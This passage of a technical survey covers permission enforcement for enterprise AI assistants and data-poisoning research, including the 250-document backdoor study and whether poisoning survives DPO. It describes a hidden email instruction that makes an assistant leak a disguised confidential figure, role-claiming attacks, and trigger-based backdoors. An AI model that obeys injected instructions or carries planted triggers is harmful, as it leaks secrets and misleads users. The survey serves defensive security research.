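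Removing a document is harder. If the company decides that nobody may read a certain finance report, it has to retrain without the report or stop using the model. Wutschitz and colleagues warn that because retraining is expensive, a company may be tempted to delay changes and make several at once, and that the old model can keep leaking data after someone's access should have ended.

According to Microsoft's administrator guide to Copilot Tuning, the product based on the all-documents rule, the system copies the chosen documents and records their permissions at the time of training. It doesn't update the copy when the originals change, so the customer has to retrain to include the changes. Deleting the tuned agent also deletes its model and the copied data. The agent's owner can change who may use it at any time, so the customer needs to make sure that each new user may read all the training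 documents. In a separate FAQ, Microsoft recommends treating each model "as a copy of the trained data". This is sensible advice for any fine-tuned model because it helps administrators remember to include models when they remove someone's access or delete a file.

Privacy law can also force retraining. Microsoft's instructions for model makers require it when a person whose data went into the model makes a valid deletion request under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

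### Retrieval in a shared conversation

Retrieval makes revocation easier because a program can check current permissions at each query. But checking only the user's permissions isn't enough if other people will see the answer.

Bhatt and colleagues illustrate this with an email assistant. An outsider sends an employee a message containing a hidden instruction. When the employee asks for a draft reply, the assistant retrieves a confidential figure from her mailbox and includes it in the draft in disguised form. The draft looks ordinary to her, so she sends it. She was allowed to read everything the assistant used, so a check on her permissions would have passed. A filter for confidential figures could also miss the disguised one.

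They propose that a document may enter the model's input only if every recipient may read it. In a conversation between Ben and Dev, the company's assistant could retrieve documents from the handbook, sales and finance sets. If Ana joined, it would stop using the finance set, and if Chloe joined as well, only the handbook would remain. If an outside customer joined, even the handbook would be unavailable. A hidden instruction could still distort the reply, but the input would contain no documents that the customer wasn't allowed to see.

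The same condition applies to the model. If Ana and Chloe share a conversation, the assistant can use the model trained on the handbook but neither of the larger models they use separately. Bhatt and colleagues recommend falling back to a public model when no fine-tuned model is open to every participant. They count everyone with read access to a co-written document as a recipient. By the same reasoning, if Ana joins Ben and Dev's conversation and can read the earlier messages, the assistant has to hide its previous answers about finance or ask Ben and Dev whether to share them.

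Sometimes people need to share information from a document without sharing the document. Ana might want to tell a customer the delivery date in an internal plan. Bhatt and colleagues allow the assistant to use the plan if Ana explicitly consents and reviews the draft before it goes out. If the assistant sends messages by itself, it has to leave the plan out. Consent makes the system much more usable, but the protection for that document then depends on Ana's judgement. Wutschitz and colleagues suggest showing the sender which sources contributed to a draft, which would at least give her the information she needs to decide.

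### Write access: Bell-LaPadula and Biba

Two models from the 1970s cover reading and writing more generally. The Bell-LaPadula model, which goes back to *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), protects confidentiality. It gives people, programs and files security levels, such as confidential and secret. The Biba model protects integrity and uses levels of trustworthiness instead. *Understanding Modern Banking Ledgers through Blockchain Technologies* (2015) summarises Bell-LaPadula as "no write down, no read up" and Biba as "no read down, no write up".

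Under Bell-LaPadula, a program with low clearance can't read a secret file, and a program that works with secret files can't write to a less secret folder, where it might leave a copy. An agent that reads the finance set and saves a summary in a folder open to everyone breaks the second restriction. *Privacy Assessment of Software Architectures based on Static Taint Analysis* (2016) reduces the model to the condition c(a) ≤ c(b) for every flow of information from a to b, where c is the clearance level. The recipient must have clearance for whatever it receives. Training is a flow from documents to weights and then to users, so the all-documents rule is essentially this condition with lists of readers in place of levels.

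Biba reverses the inequality. If i is the level of integrity, information may flow from a to b only if i(a) ≥ i(b). A model therefore can't have a higher level than the least trustworthy document in its training data, and that document can't have a higher level than the least trusted person able to change it. For a model M trained on documents d₁ to dₙ:

readers(M) = readers(d₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(dₙ)

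writers(M) = writers(d₁) ∪ … ∪ writers(dₙ)

The people who may use the model are those who may read every training document, but anyone who can write even one of those documents can influence it. Each additional document can only shrink the first group and enlarge the second. Suppose Chloe edits the handbook, Ana edits the sales set and files customers' letters there, and Ben and Dev edit the finance set. A model trained on all three has two permitted users, but four employees and every customer whose letter Ana has filed can influence it.

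Under Biba, this confidential finance model is no more trustworthy than a customer's letter, so a payment program that requires higher integrity shouldn't act on the model's answers. This is a worst-case limit, since one letter may change the model very little. Only experiments can show how much influence a given number of documents has. Still, the limit is a useful warning for companies that restrict who can use a model and then assume it is safe from outsiders.

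Strict Biba would leave many companies with little to train on, so practical systems allow trusted reviewers to raise a document's level. *FreeBSD Mandatory Access Control Usage for Implementing Enterprise Security Policies* (2007) describes a setup in which an employee may not base decisions on data from less trusted colleagues unless a reviewer he trusts promotes it first. Ana could review customers' letters in the same way, but the guarantee would then depend on her noticing poisoned text.

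Confidentiality and integrity need separate labels. Ray's lecture notes (2018) show that if one label covers both, Bell-LaPadula and Biba impose conflicting restrictions and no information can move between levels. The company's handbook needs a low confidentiality label because everyone reads it, and a high integrity label because everyone relies on it. Designers still tend to start with confidentiality. *enclawed* (2026), a security design for single-user AI assistants, adopts Bell-LaPadula as its main model because its intended users mostly handle data such as health records and embargoed research, and leaves Biba for future work.

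Changing labels caused difficulty long before fine-tuning. Some defenders of Bell-LaPadula argued that it implicitly forbids changing the level of an object in use, a condition called tranquility. McLean (1987) replied that the published model contains no such condition, and that a model that enforced it without exception would be too restrictive. A company that fine-tunes models has a similar problem, because its proof applies to the permissions on one day, but it can't reasonably freeze those permissions for as long as it uses the fine-tuned model.

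### Differential privacy

Differential privacy allows restricted documents into training but limits how much any one of them can affect the result. The training program caps each record's contribution and adds random noise. A training method f is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible models,

Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[f(D′) ∈ S] + δ

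A small ε means that including a record barely changes the probability of any result. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for exceptions to that limit. When both are zero, including the record has no effect. Wutschitz and colleagues point out that this case is equivalent to non-interference if users may read the data they contribute.

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Suppose that Ana wants to know whether a warning letter was in the training data. Let D contain the letter and let D′ be the same dataset without it. Let S be the set of models that would lead her to answer yes. Then Pr[f(D) ∈ S] is her true-positive rate, the chance that she says yes when the letter was there, and Pr[f(D′) ∈ S] is her false-positive rate, the chance that she says yes when it wasn't. Substituting these into the definition gives

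true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 2, δ close to zero and a false-positive rate of 1%, the limit is 7.39 × 1%, or about 7.4%. Ana would miss the letter at least 92% of the time. Random guessing with the same false-positive rate would find it 1% of the time, so some leakage is possible. The limit holds regardless of her method, her computing power or what she knows about the other records.

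The same inequality also limits poisoning by a single record. If an unwanted behaviour would appear in 0.1% of training runs without the record, adding it could raise that rate to at most about 0.74% when ε = 2. The inequality is one of the few formal limits on what someone with write access can do.

Both limits quickly disappear when several records matter. Suppose that five finance documents mention the same planned takeover. To compare training with and without that fact, remove the documents one at a time and apply the definition at each step. Each step multiplies the probability by e^ε again, so five steps give e^(5ε). The small allowance grows too, to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^(4ε)). With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, the limits at a 1% false-positive rate are:

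| Records that contain the fact | Exponent | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 54.6% |
| 3 | 6 | No useful limit |
| 5 | 10 | No useful limit |

For five records, the formula gives a limit of more than 22,000%. Applying the definition to the models that lead Ana to answer no lowers the limit to 99.996%, but neither limit offers practical protection.

A developer can protect a larger unit than one record. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) notes that most earlier work on language models protected individual records. It studies fine-tuning that protects everything one user contributed. This user-level protection would treat the five takeover documents as one unit and restore the 7.4% limit if Ben wrote them all, but it wouldn't help if five colleagues wrote one each. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that differential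 privacy needs a uniform definition of where a secret begins and ends, which is very hard, if not impossible, to give for language. People quote emails, forward them and discuss the same news in different words.

Retraining on the same data also weakens the guarantee. Two models trained with ε = 2 each have a combined ε of up to 4 under the simplest calculation, so the much weaker limit in the second row of the table applies to an attacker who can query both. A company that retrains every month has to divide its total ε among all the models or keep finding new data.

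No value of ε is safe for every purpose. According to Wutschitz and colleagues, only values up to 1 offer meaningful protection in theory, but values as high as 10 have stopped attacks in practice. At ε = 10, the formula gives no useful limit at a 1% false-positive rate even for a single record, so confidence in such values has to come mainly from testing models trained with differential privacy.

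### Strict rules or one model for everyone

Bhatt and colleagues hold that only deterministic access control, which gives the same answer every time, can reliably keep company secrets from unauthorised employees. They object to differential privacy because it permits some leakage by design and often needs a large ε to produce a useful model. It also protects individual records, while a department's secrets usually span many records. This mismatch can be serious. The separately protected collections in Tiwari and colleagues' text data contain between 3,000 and 900,000 samples. To keep the combined exponent at 2 for even the smallest collection, a developer would need an ε of about 0.0007 for each sample, and the added noise would probably prevent the model from learning much.

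Differential privacy can allow everyone to use one model. Wutschitz and colleagues, who also work at Microsoft, say that once an organisation has agreed on an acceptable ε, private training can count as declassification, a deliberate decision to let more people use the result. Eve could then benefit from patterns in sales and finance documents that she isn't allowed to read. The company also wouldn't have to maintain several models or withdraw one each time somebody changed jobs. Wutschitz and colleagues don't recommend this for every case, and they warn that it requires independent contributions, which is often unrealistic where people work together.

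Tiwari and colleagues favour strict separation for companies. They accept that differential privacy may suit a service with millions of users whose data needs separate protection, because training a part of the model for each user would cost too much. Google had already used differential privacy in this kind of setting. *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (2022) describes Google's language model as the first launched with a formal guarantee for each user whose data went into training. The guarantee is 0.81 on a related measure, which converts by a standard method to an ε of about 7.5 when δ is one in a million, so even this prominent example offers a weak formal limit.

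For the company's finance and personnel sets, Bhatt and colleagues have the better argument. Several people write about the same budget or disciplinary case, so a limit on one record or one author doesn't match what the company needs to protect. But their claim that only strict rules are reliable is too strong, because those rules fail completely when a list is wrong. Differential privacy doesn't use the lists, so it could serve as a second layer. If a wrong entry let one unique personnel file into the training data, an ε of 2 would still limit what Eve could find out about it. If someone had opened the whole personnel folder to the company, differential privacy would offer almost no protection.

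## Experiments on enforcing permissions in models and retrieval

A company can correctly decide who may learn from which documents and still build an assistant that doesn't enforce those permissions. When one service answers people with different rights, some part of it has to apply each person's permissions to each question. *Permit* (2026) divides existing methods into those that train a model to follow one set of safety norms and those that apply explicit rules to inputs, weights, retrieved text or outputs. For security, this distinction matters less than whether restricted data can affect the answer at all.

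| Where the permission applies | Does restricted data reach the computation? | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modules for each set of data | No | Sign-in and the program that selects the modules |
| Search over permitted documents only | No | Sign-in, access control lists and the search program |
| Two models with combined predictions | Yes | The division of secrets between the models |
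| Changes to the model's internal activity | Yes | The model's response to those changes |
| Instructions or training to refuse | Yes, or the model can request it | The model's judgement on every question |

### Separate modules for each set of data

Jayaraman and colleagues keep one shared model and train a separate adapter on each set of documents. An adapter is a small group of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. The researchers call a set of records that require the same credentials a security domain. The company's handbook, sales, finance and personnel sets would be four domains.

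Their definition of correct enforcement depends on which weights produced an answer. Let S_u be the domains that user u may read, and let W_s be the weights that training on domain s changed. A response to u is "relevant", whether or not it addresses the question, if the model generated it using only the weights W_s for domains in S_u and weights that no domain changed. A mechanism is correct if every response to every user is relevant. If a bug attached the finance adapter while Ana was asking for the office address, the response would not be relevant, even if it contained only the address.

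A program outside the model identifies Ana and selects her adapters, so she can't reach the finance adapter by rewording her question. Like the all-documents rule, this protection depends on a secure sign-in and on a shared model that was never trained on restricted documents.

Jayaraman and colleagues tested three ways to serve users with access to several domains:

- Activate trains one adapter per domain, switches on all the adapters a user may use and averages their effects. Ana would get the handbook and sales adapters together.
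- Merge also trains one adapter per domain, but combines the weights of the permitted adapters into a single new adapter before anyone asks a question.
- Union trains a new adapter on the pooled documents of each combination that users need. The company would train four, one for each of the pairings that the all-documents rule allows.

Union is essentially that rule applied to adapters, which are much cheaper to train and store than whole models.

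To check that an implementation really keeps domains apart, the researchers propose a measure called access advantage. An auditor signs in with access to S_u, asks questions about those domains, then signs in with access to a set S_v that has nothing in common with S_u and asks the same questions. The system achieves an advantage of α if

E[relv(f(q), S_u) ⊖ relv(f(q), S_v)] ≥ α

where f(q) is the model's response to question q, relv scores from 0 to 1 how much the response reflects the given domains, E is the average over questions about S_u and over the possible sets S_v, and ⊖ is whatever comparison suits the score. The auditor needs special accounts for this. All five of the company's employees may read the handbook, so no two of them have completely separate rights.

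One form of the measure, the Utility Gap Index, compares answer quality. If an account with finance access gets 70% of finance questions right and an account with only personnel access gets 25%, the gap is 0.45. The other form, the Domain Distinguishability Index, uses membership inference. With one domain's adapter active, the auditor tests how well an attack distinguishes that domain's training records from another domain's. The usual score is the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random outside record, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Privacy researchers normally want this score to be low, but here a high score is good because the user is allowed to read the training records and the score shows that the two adapters learned different things.

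The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on five public datasets. The results given here are for Llama. The distinguishability scores come from an attack that uses a second model for comparison, and the utility gaps count only answers that match word for word.

| Dataset | Training records | Domains | Distinguishability, one domain active | Utility gap with two domains: Activate / Merge / Union |
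|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, questions on hazardous knowledge | 2,936 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.27 / 0.21 / 0.34 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 360 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.31 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 4,089 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.20 / 0.18 / 0.59 |
| RCV1, news stories | 45,622 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.03 / 0.04 / 0.24 |
| PubMedQA, biomedical questions | 200,000 | 10 | 1.00 | Close to zero on other quality measures |

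Union had the largest gap on every dataset with a word-for-word score. Activate's adapters interfered with one another, and its performance collapsed beyond two domains. Merge did slightly worse than Activate on most datasets with two domains, but better with more than two. On SimpleQA, only Union kept its gap when users had access to more than four domains.

A small utility gap doesn't mean that data leaked. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that a gap above 0.2 in word-for-word accuracy is enough to conclude that access control works. Activate falls far below that on RCV1, although it keeps the domains' weights just as separate there as on WMDP. PubMedQA has almost no gap because its domains are artificial groups of similar questions made by a program, so an adapter trained on one group can answer another group's questions almost as well. The researchers therefore prefer the distinguishability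 score, though its results are weaker under a strict test. With two SimpleQA domains active under Union, the same attack found only 58% of training records when it was allowed to mislabel 1% of the others.

Both measures are averages over many records, so a high score on either doesn't rule out a leak. The audit is well suited to catching a program that attaches the wrong adapter, but it would probably miss a single document filed in the wrong domain.

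The experiments also leave out much of what makes company permissions difficult. The domains are mostly subjects in public test sets, and the researchers acknowledge that their approach doesn't support deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps or scale well beyond a handful of domains. Each setting had only one training run. The case for separate adapters therefore rests mainly on the design. The experiments show that small models can use the separated knowledge and that combining it has a drawback.

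### Checking permissions around a search

Jayaraman and colleagues extend their definition of a relevant response to retrieval, where a response is relevant if the search program retrieved text only from domains the user may read. They knew of no earlier formal or empirical work measuring how well access control performs in retrieval systems, and they left a thorough evaluation out of their study.

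Most retrieval systems use vector search, in which a program turns each passage and the question into lists of numbers and finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The program can check permissions before, during or after this search. All three approaches keep restricted text out of the model if the check finishes before the passages enter the model's input, but they have different drawbacks.

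| When the program checks | Cost in speed and storage | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Quick if the user may read few passages; a separate index for each group of users takes more storage | Complete, if the program compares the question with every permitted passage |
| During the search | The program may visit many forbidden passages on the way to permitted ones | Can miss good passages, because fast indexes take shortcuts |
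| After the search | Simple, but the program may have to fetch many extra passages | Few or no results if the closest passages are restricted |

Suppose Eve is allowed to read 1% of the passages in the store, and these are spread evenly through the search results. A program that checks permissions after searching has to fetch about 1,000 passages to find 10 she can read. If it fetches only 50, it has a 60% chance of finding none. Real search results are less even. A question about holidays would bring up the handbook first, which she can read, while a question about next year's budget might bring up hundreds of finance passages before anything she can read.

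Checking permissions during a search is difficult because of how the index is structured. A common design links each passage to its near neighbours, and the program follows these links towards passages close to the question. If the program skips forbidden passages, it can lose the path to a permitted one. Passing through them without returning them keeps the path but takes longer.

Checking permissions after retrieval also reveals information about the restricted documents. If the program fetches 10 passages and Eve receives two, she can infer that eight passages she may not read were among the closest matches. If someone deleted the finance set, handbook passages would move up to fill the gaps and her answer could change. The system therefore violates non-interference, which requires restricted documents to have no effect on her answers. A shared index can have a subtler version of this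 problem, because restricted passages influence which shortcuts the program takes during the search. Searching only the permitted passages, with an index built only from them, avoids both problems.

For a small set of personnel or finance documents, checking permissions before the search is usually the best choice, because comparing a question with a few thousand passages takes little time. A company with millions of documents and hundreds of overlapping groups may have to accept a shared index. It can check permissions again before any text enters the model's input, which protects the contents of the documents even if the search reveals that some exist.

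*DOMBA* treats retrieval as a complement to fine-tuning, because retrieved documents may not be enough to change a model's writing style or teach it an organisation's terminology.

### Combining models that know different secrets

*DOMBA* allows training on restricted documents but makes the system unlikely to produce a secret that only one of two models was trained on. The developer divides the access levels into two groups and trains a model on each group's documents. For every access level, the developer then fine-tunes a copy of the other group's model on that level's documents. A user with that access level gets a pair of models that were both trained on the permitted documents, while at most one of them should have been trained on any given restricted secret.

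When the system chooses the next token, it gives more weight to the less enthusiastic model. For each model, it first divides a token's probability by the geometric mean of the probabilities of all tokens. Call the results x and y. One way to combine them is the harmonic mean:

f(x, y) = 2xy / (x + y)

Suppose the assistant is completing a sentence about a disciplinary case. The model that saw the personnel files gives the employee's name a relative score of 100, and the other model gives it 1. An ordinary average would be 50.5, so the name would stand out. The harmonic mean can never be more than twice the lower score, and here it is 1.98. If both models had seen the document, both scores would be high and the name could appear, which is correct for a user allowed to read the document.

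A token's exposure is the ratio of its relative score in the combined model to its score in one of the original models. If the system takes the minimum of the two scores instead of the harmonic mean, exposure over either model is at most √A, where A is the geometric mean, over all tokens, of the factor by which the two models' scores differ. With A = 4, no token can become more than twice as prominent as it was in the model without the secret. No other way of combining the models can guarantee a lower maximum. But the limit applies to each token separately, so exposure over a five-token secret could reach 2⁵ = 32.

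The limit is useful only if the two groups don't share secrets. If Ben's budget figures also appear in sales documents, the developer has to put the sales and finance sets in the same group. A company where many departments discuss the same projects might be unable to divide its documents. The experiments also gave each user only one access level, but four of the five employees in the company example need at least two sets.

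Because organisations don't publish their restricted documents, *DOMBA* used two substitute datasets. One had 22,742 reviews of 50 films, with each film as an access level and cast members' names as the secrets. The other had 10,829 recipes for 10 kinds of dish, with distinctive ingredients as the secrets. The tests included a measure of worst-case exposure, an attack that tries to infer secrets, and a check on whether the model favoured "canary" phrases planted in the training data. *DOMBA* reports that its models protected restricted information and were about as useful as unprotected models. But the base model was OpenAI's original GPT from 2018, and film reviews overlap less than colleagues' emails about a shared project, so the result is encouraging mainly for organisations with clearly separate departments.

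### Steering the model while it answers

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* changes a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it processes a question, without changing its weights. The method, AAAC, relies on the finding that when researchers gave a model the same question under different permissions, the activations in its middle layers formed separate clusters.

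AAAC works in these steps:

1. Use labelled examples to find the average activation for each permission class at a few chosen layers. These averages are called anchors.
2. When a user asks a question, measure how far its activations are from the anchor for that user's permission.
3. Answer normally if the distance is small, and refuse if it is very large.
4. In between, adjust the activations and then let the model answer.

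If h is the current activation, c_p the anchor for the user's permission and c_j the anchors for forbidden classes, the adjustment is

α(c_p − h) − β Σ(c_j − h)

The first term pulls the activation towards the user's anchor, and the second pushes it away from the other anchors. The constants α and β set the strength of each effect. This α is unrelated to the α in access advantage.

To test AAAC, the researchers used GPT-4 to help write 11,000 synthetic questions about five departments, then checked the questions by hand. In the attacks, users with low privileges tried to get restricted answers, for instance by claiming another role.

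| Model | Successful attacks, no permission rules | Successful attacks, rules in the prompt | Successful attacks, AAAC | Extra time with AAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 90.3% | 27.8% | 9.3% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.7% | 27.8% | 10.1% | 25.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 89.4% | 31.0% | 8.4% | 10.3% |

AAAC's headline reduction of about 90% is relative to a system that never told the model what the user was allowed to know. Compared with putting the rules in the prompt, AAAC removed about two-thirds of successful attacks. That is a substantial improvement, but the study assumes an attacker can ask unlimited questions, and one success is enough to reveal a salary. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, an attacker would have a 61% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, though real attempts aren't independent.

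It is also unclear how much the steering itself contributes. On ordinary questions, AAAC reduced the measured violation rate from 2.5–4.7% without rules to 0.5–0.9%. But when the researchers varied the two strengths separately, setting either α or β to zero gave the same violation rate as the chosen value. The test may have been too small to show a difference, or the refusals for large distances may have prevented many of the violations. The researchers also acknowledge that AAAC may work less well when permissions legitimately overlap or an answer combines information from several departments, and they tested only single questions, not conversations.

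*Permit* also controls what a model generates by intervening in its internal representations, rather than treating permissions as a general safety preference or leaving them entirely to an outside filter. One model could then give different users suitably detailed answers without a separate adapter for each group. However, the model's weights still contain the restricted information, so a failed intervention can expose it.

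### Training a model to refuse by role

The simplest method is to tell the model who is asking and what that person may see. Jayaraman and colleagues tested a version of this for comparison and found it ineffective. The method relies on the model to ignore information it has already received or learned, and *Chain-of-Authorization* observed that models often fail to do this.

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) measured how reliably models apply explicit rules. The models had to turn ordinary questions into SQL, the language used to query databases, or refuse if the user's role didn't permit access to the necessary data. The researchers added four roles to each of 153 databases from the Spider collection and 80 from BIRD, a harder one. One role could read everything, one only some tables, one only certain columns, and one very little. A conventional program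 used the rules to determine the correct decision for each question.

The researchers compared three designs. In the first, one model decides whether to allow the request and writes the query. In the second, one model writes the query and another checks it against the user's permissions. In the third, the researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of correct answers and refusals from Spider. The table gives error rates for prompts without worked examples, calculated from the published precision and recall.

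| Model and design | Spider: forbidden requests allowed | Spider: refusals that were wrong | BIRD: forbidden requests allowed | BIRD: refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one step | 29.2% | 8.8% | 23.8% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, two steps | 13.8% | 10.7% | 5.3% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B), one step | 8.1% | 24.1% | 6.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B), two steps | 13.2% | 10.2% | 5.2% | 22.7% |
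| Mistral-7B, one step | 43.9% | 35.8% | 38.7% | 49.8% |
| Mistral-7B, two steps | 15.8% | 9.1% | 13.1% | 23.1% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 7.1% | 6.4% | 19.3% | 43.8% |

The second check usually helped, and it helped the weakest model most. But Klisura and colleagues overstate the result by calling the improvement consistent. With DeepSeek-R1 on Spider, the two-step design allowed more forbidden requests than the one-step design. When the prompts included worked examples, GPT-4o-mini also had a lower combined score with the two-step design on both collections.

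Fine-tuning gave the best results on Spider but transferred poorly to BIRD, where the fine-tuned Mistral model allowed almost a fifth of forbidden requests and nearly half of its refusals were wrong. Every design did worse with longer policies. On BIRD, moving from short to long policies lowered the two-step design's combined score for precision and recall from 0.90 to 0.69, and the fine-tuned model's from 0.77 to 0.55. The experiments used fixed, unambiguous rules for artificial roles, whereas real company permissions often overlap or change, and a determined user may try to mislead the model.

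A company can enforce database permissions without relying on the model by running each query under the user's own database account. The database will then block access to forbidden tables and columns, whatever the model wrote. Klisura and colleagues used a similar fixed check to mark the models' decisions, so even the lowest error rate in the table is worse than that of an available alternative. A model that understands permissions could still be useful for explaining a refusal or suggesting a question that the user may ask. This understanding matters more for tasks such as writing a summary, where the researchers expect violations to be subtler and harder to measure.

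## Experiments on poisoning

Researchers measure the influence of a few documents by adding their own to a training set or retrieval store and comparing the resulting system with a clean one. The Biba rule limits how far a company should trust a model trained on a customer's letter, but it doesn't measure how much the letter changes the model.

### How poisoned examples change a model

Training repeatedly shows the model a small batch of examples, measures its error and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. In its simplest form, each adjustment is

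w_new = w − ηg

where w stands for the weights, g is the direction in which the average error on the batch rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Poisoned examples contribute to g in the same way as clean ones. If they all pair a rare phrase with the same kind of response, their contributions add up over the course of training. Clean examples do little to cancel them because the phrase doesn't occur there.

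*TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for poisoned data, derives that a small set of poisoned examples can prevail over a much larger clean set only if the poisoned examples share a pattern frequent or influential enough to shift what the model learns. The attacker therefore can't make every poisoned document completely different, and a defender can look for the shared pattern.

A backdoor affects only people whose input contains the trigger. A false belief, such as an unfounded preference for one company's products, needs no trigger and affects everybody who asks about the subject. An attacker may also want to make the model worse at everything.

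The text an attacker must write depends on the stage. Poison for pretraining can be an ordinary web page. For fine-tuning, it is typically a question with a bad answer. For preference data, it is a comparison that marks the worse of two answers as better, so that later training rewards the worse answer. For a retrieval store, it is a document that the search program will select for the target question.

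### The 250-document result

Until 2025, researchers usually described the strength of a pretraining attack as a percentage of the training data. In October that year, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the percentage mattered (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using a computing budget efficiently, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. The team also trained the two smallest models on half and twice as many tokens per weight.

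The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each dataset at random positions and trained every combination three times, which made 72 models. The planted behaviour was harmless, as the model was only supposed to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model.

To measure the attack's success, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and gibberish scores very high. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had clearly deteriorated. At every model size, the rise exceeded 200 with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

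According to the charts in Anthropic's summary of the study, 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 500 in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The curves were much closer together with 500 documents. "Near-constant" is therefore a fair description, and the larger models were no more resistant than the smallest at 250 documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, the share of the training data was

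420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

or about one token in 619,000. The table compares this with a threat model in which the attacker needs 0.1% of the data, a figure that earlier work had used, and assumes documents of the same length.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
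| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

If an attacker had to poison a certain percentage of the training data, a developer could expect a larger dataset to protect the model, because the attacker would have to write more. If the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, a larger dataset offers no such protection, and collecting it usually means copying from more places where strangers can write. A threat model should therefore include an estimate of how many documents one outsider could get into the training data. The company with the staff assistant might limit how many documents from any one customer go into fine-tuning, although a customer could get around that by writing under several names.

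Souly and colleagues checked the result in two other settings. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned examples when they packed many into each batch. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

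In the other setting, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack, and a smaller set of runs on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same pattern.

Later fine-tuning experiments had broadly similar results. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) used 100 poisoned examples to make a model reveal more of its training data, and the effect stayed about the same when the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) planted backdoors in adapters. A reliable backdoor took 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion weights and 15 in one with 7 billion. The difference is uncertain because there were so few repeated runs, but the larger model at least didn't need more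 examples.

Fine-tuning can also plant a narrow bias without a trigger phrase. In *PoisonForge* (2026), ten poisoned examples biased a model's answers on one chosen task and had almost no effect on other tasks. In one version, the poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the models inserted an average of 39 different years, so a filter that searched outputs for the original seven would have missed most of the effect. It was harder to bias a model towards people's names in general, or to poison tasks with long answers.

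### General damage depends on the share

The fixed number doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to make the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares of corrupted text and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. If ε is the poisoned share, their results approximately follow

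Δ ≈ Cε^a

where C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. Smooth models of learning generally predict a = 2. At its best setting, a model's error is flat in every direction, so moving the weights by an amount proportional to ε raises the error in proportion to ε². Halving the poison would then quarter the damage. The fitted exponents weren't whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare but informative examples in the data. In their simplified model, a quantity q describes how common extreme examples are. The exponent is q/(q + 2) when the dataset grows in step with the model and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. With q = 2, cutting the poison to a quarter halves the damage in the first case and quarters it in the second.

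The formulas come from a simplified regression problem, and it is still a hypothesis that they apply to language models. But the experiments support treating the two goals separately in a threat model. Adding clean data dilutes general damage, but there is much less reason to expect it to remove a backdoor.

### Whether later training removes the poison

Fine-tuning and preference training after pretraining might remove a backdoor. Developers often do the preference training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive realistic fine-tuning and preference training.

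An earlier study did. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models as chatbots and applied DPO. They tried four attacks:

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Did it persist? |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Yes, for up to 100% of prompts |
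| Repeating the confidential text in the model's input | Yes | Yes, and more strongly in larger models |
| Preferring one product, or asserting a false fact | No | Yes |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |

The trigger for harmful requests still had an effect, often making the model incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been trained long enough to learn a more complicated behaviour, so the negative result may not hold for more capable models.

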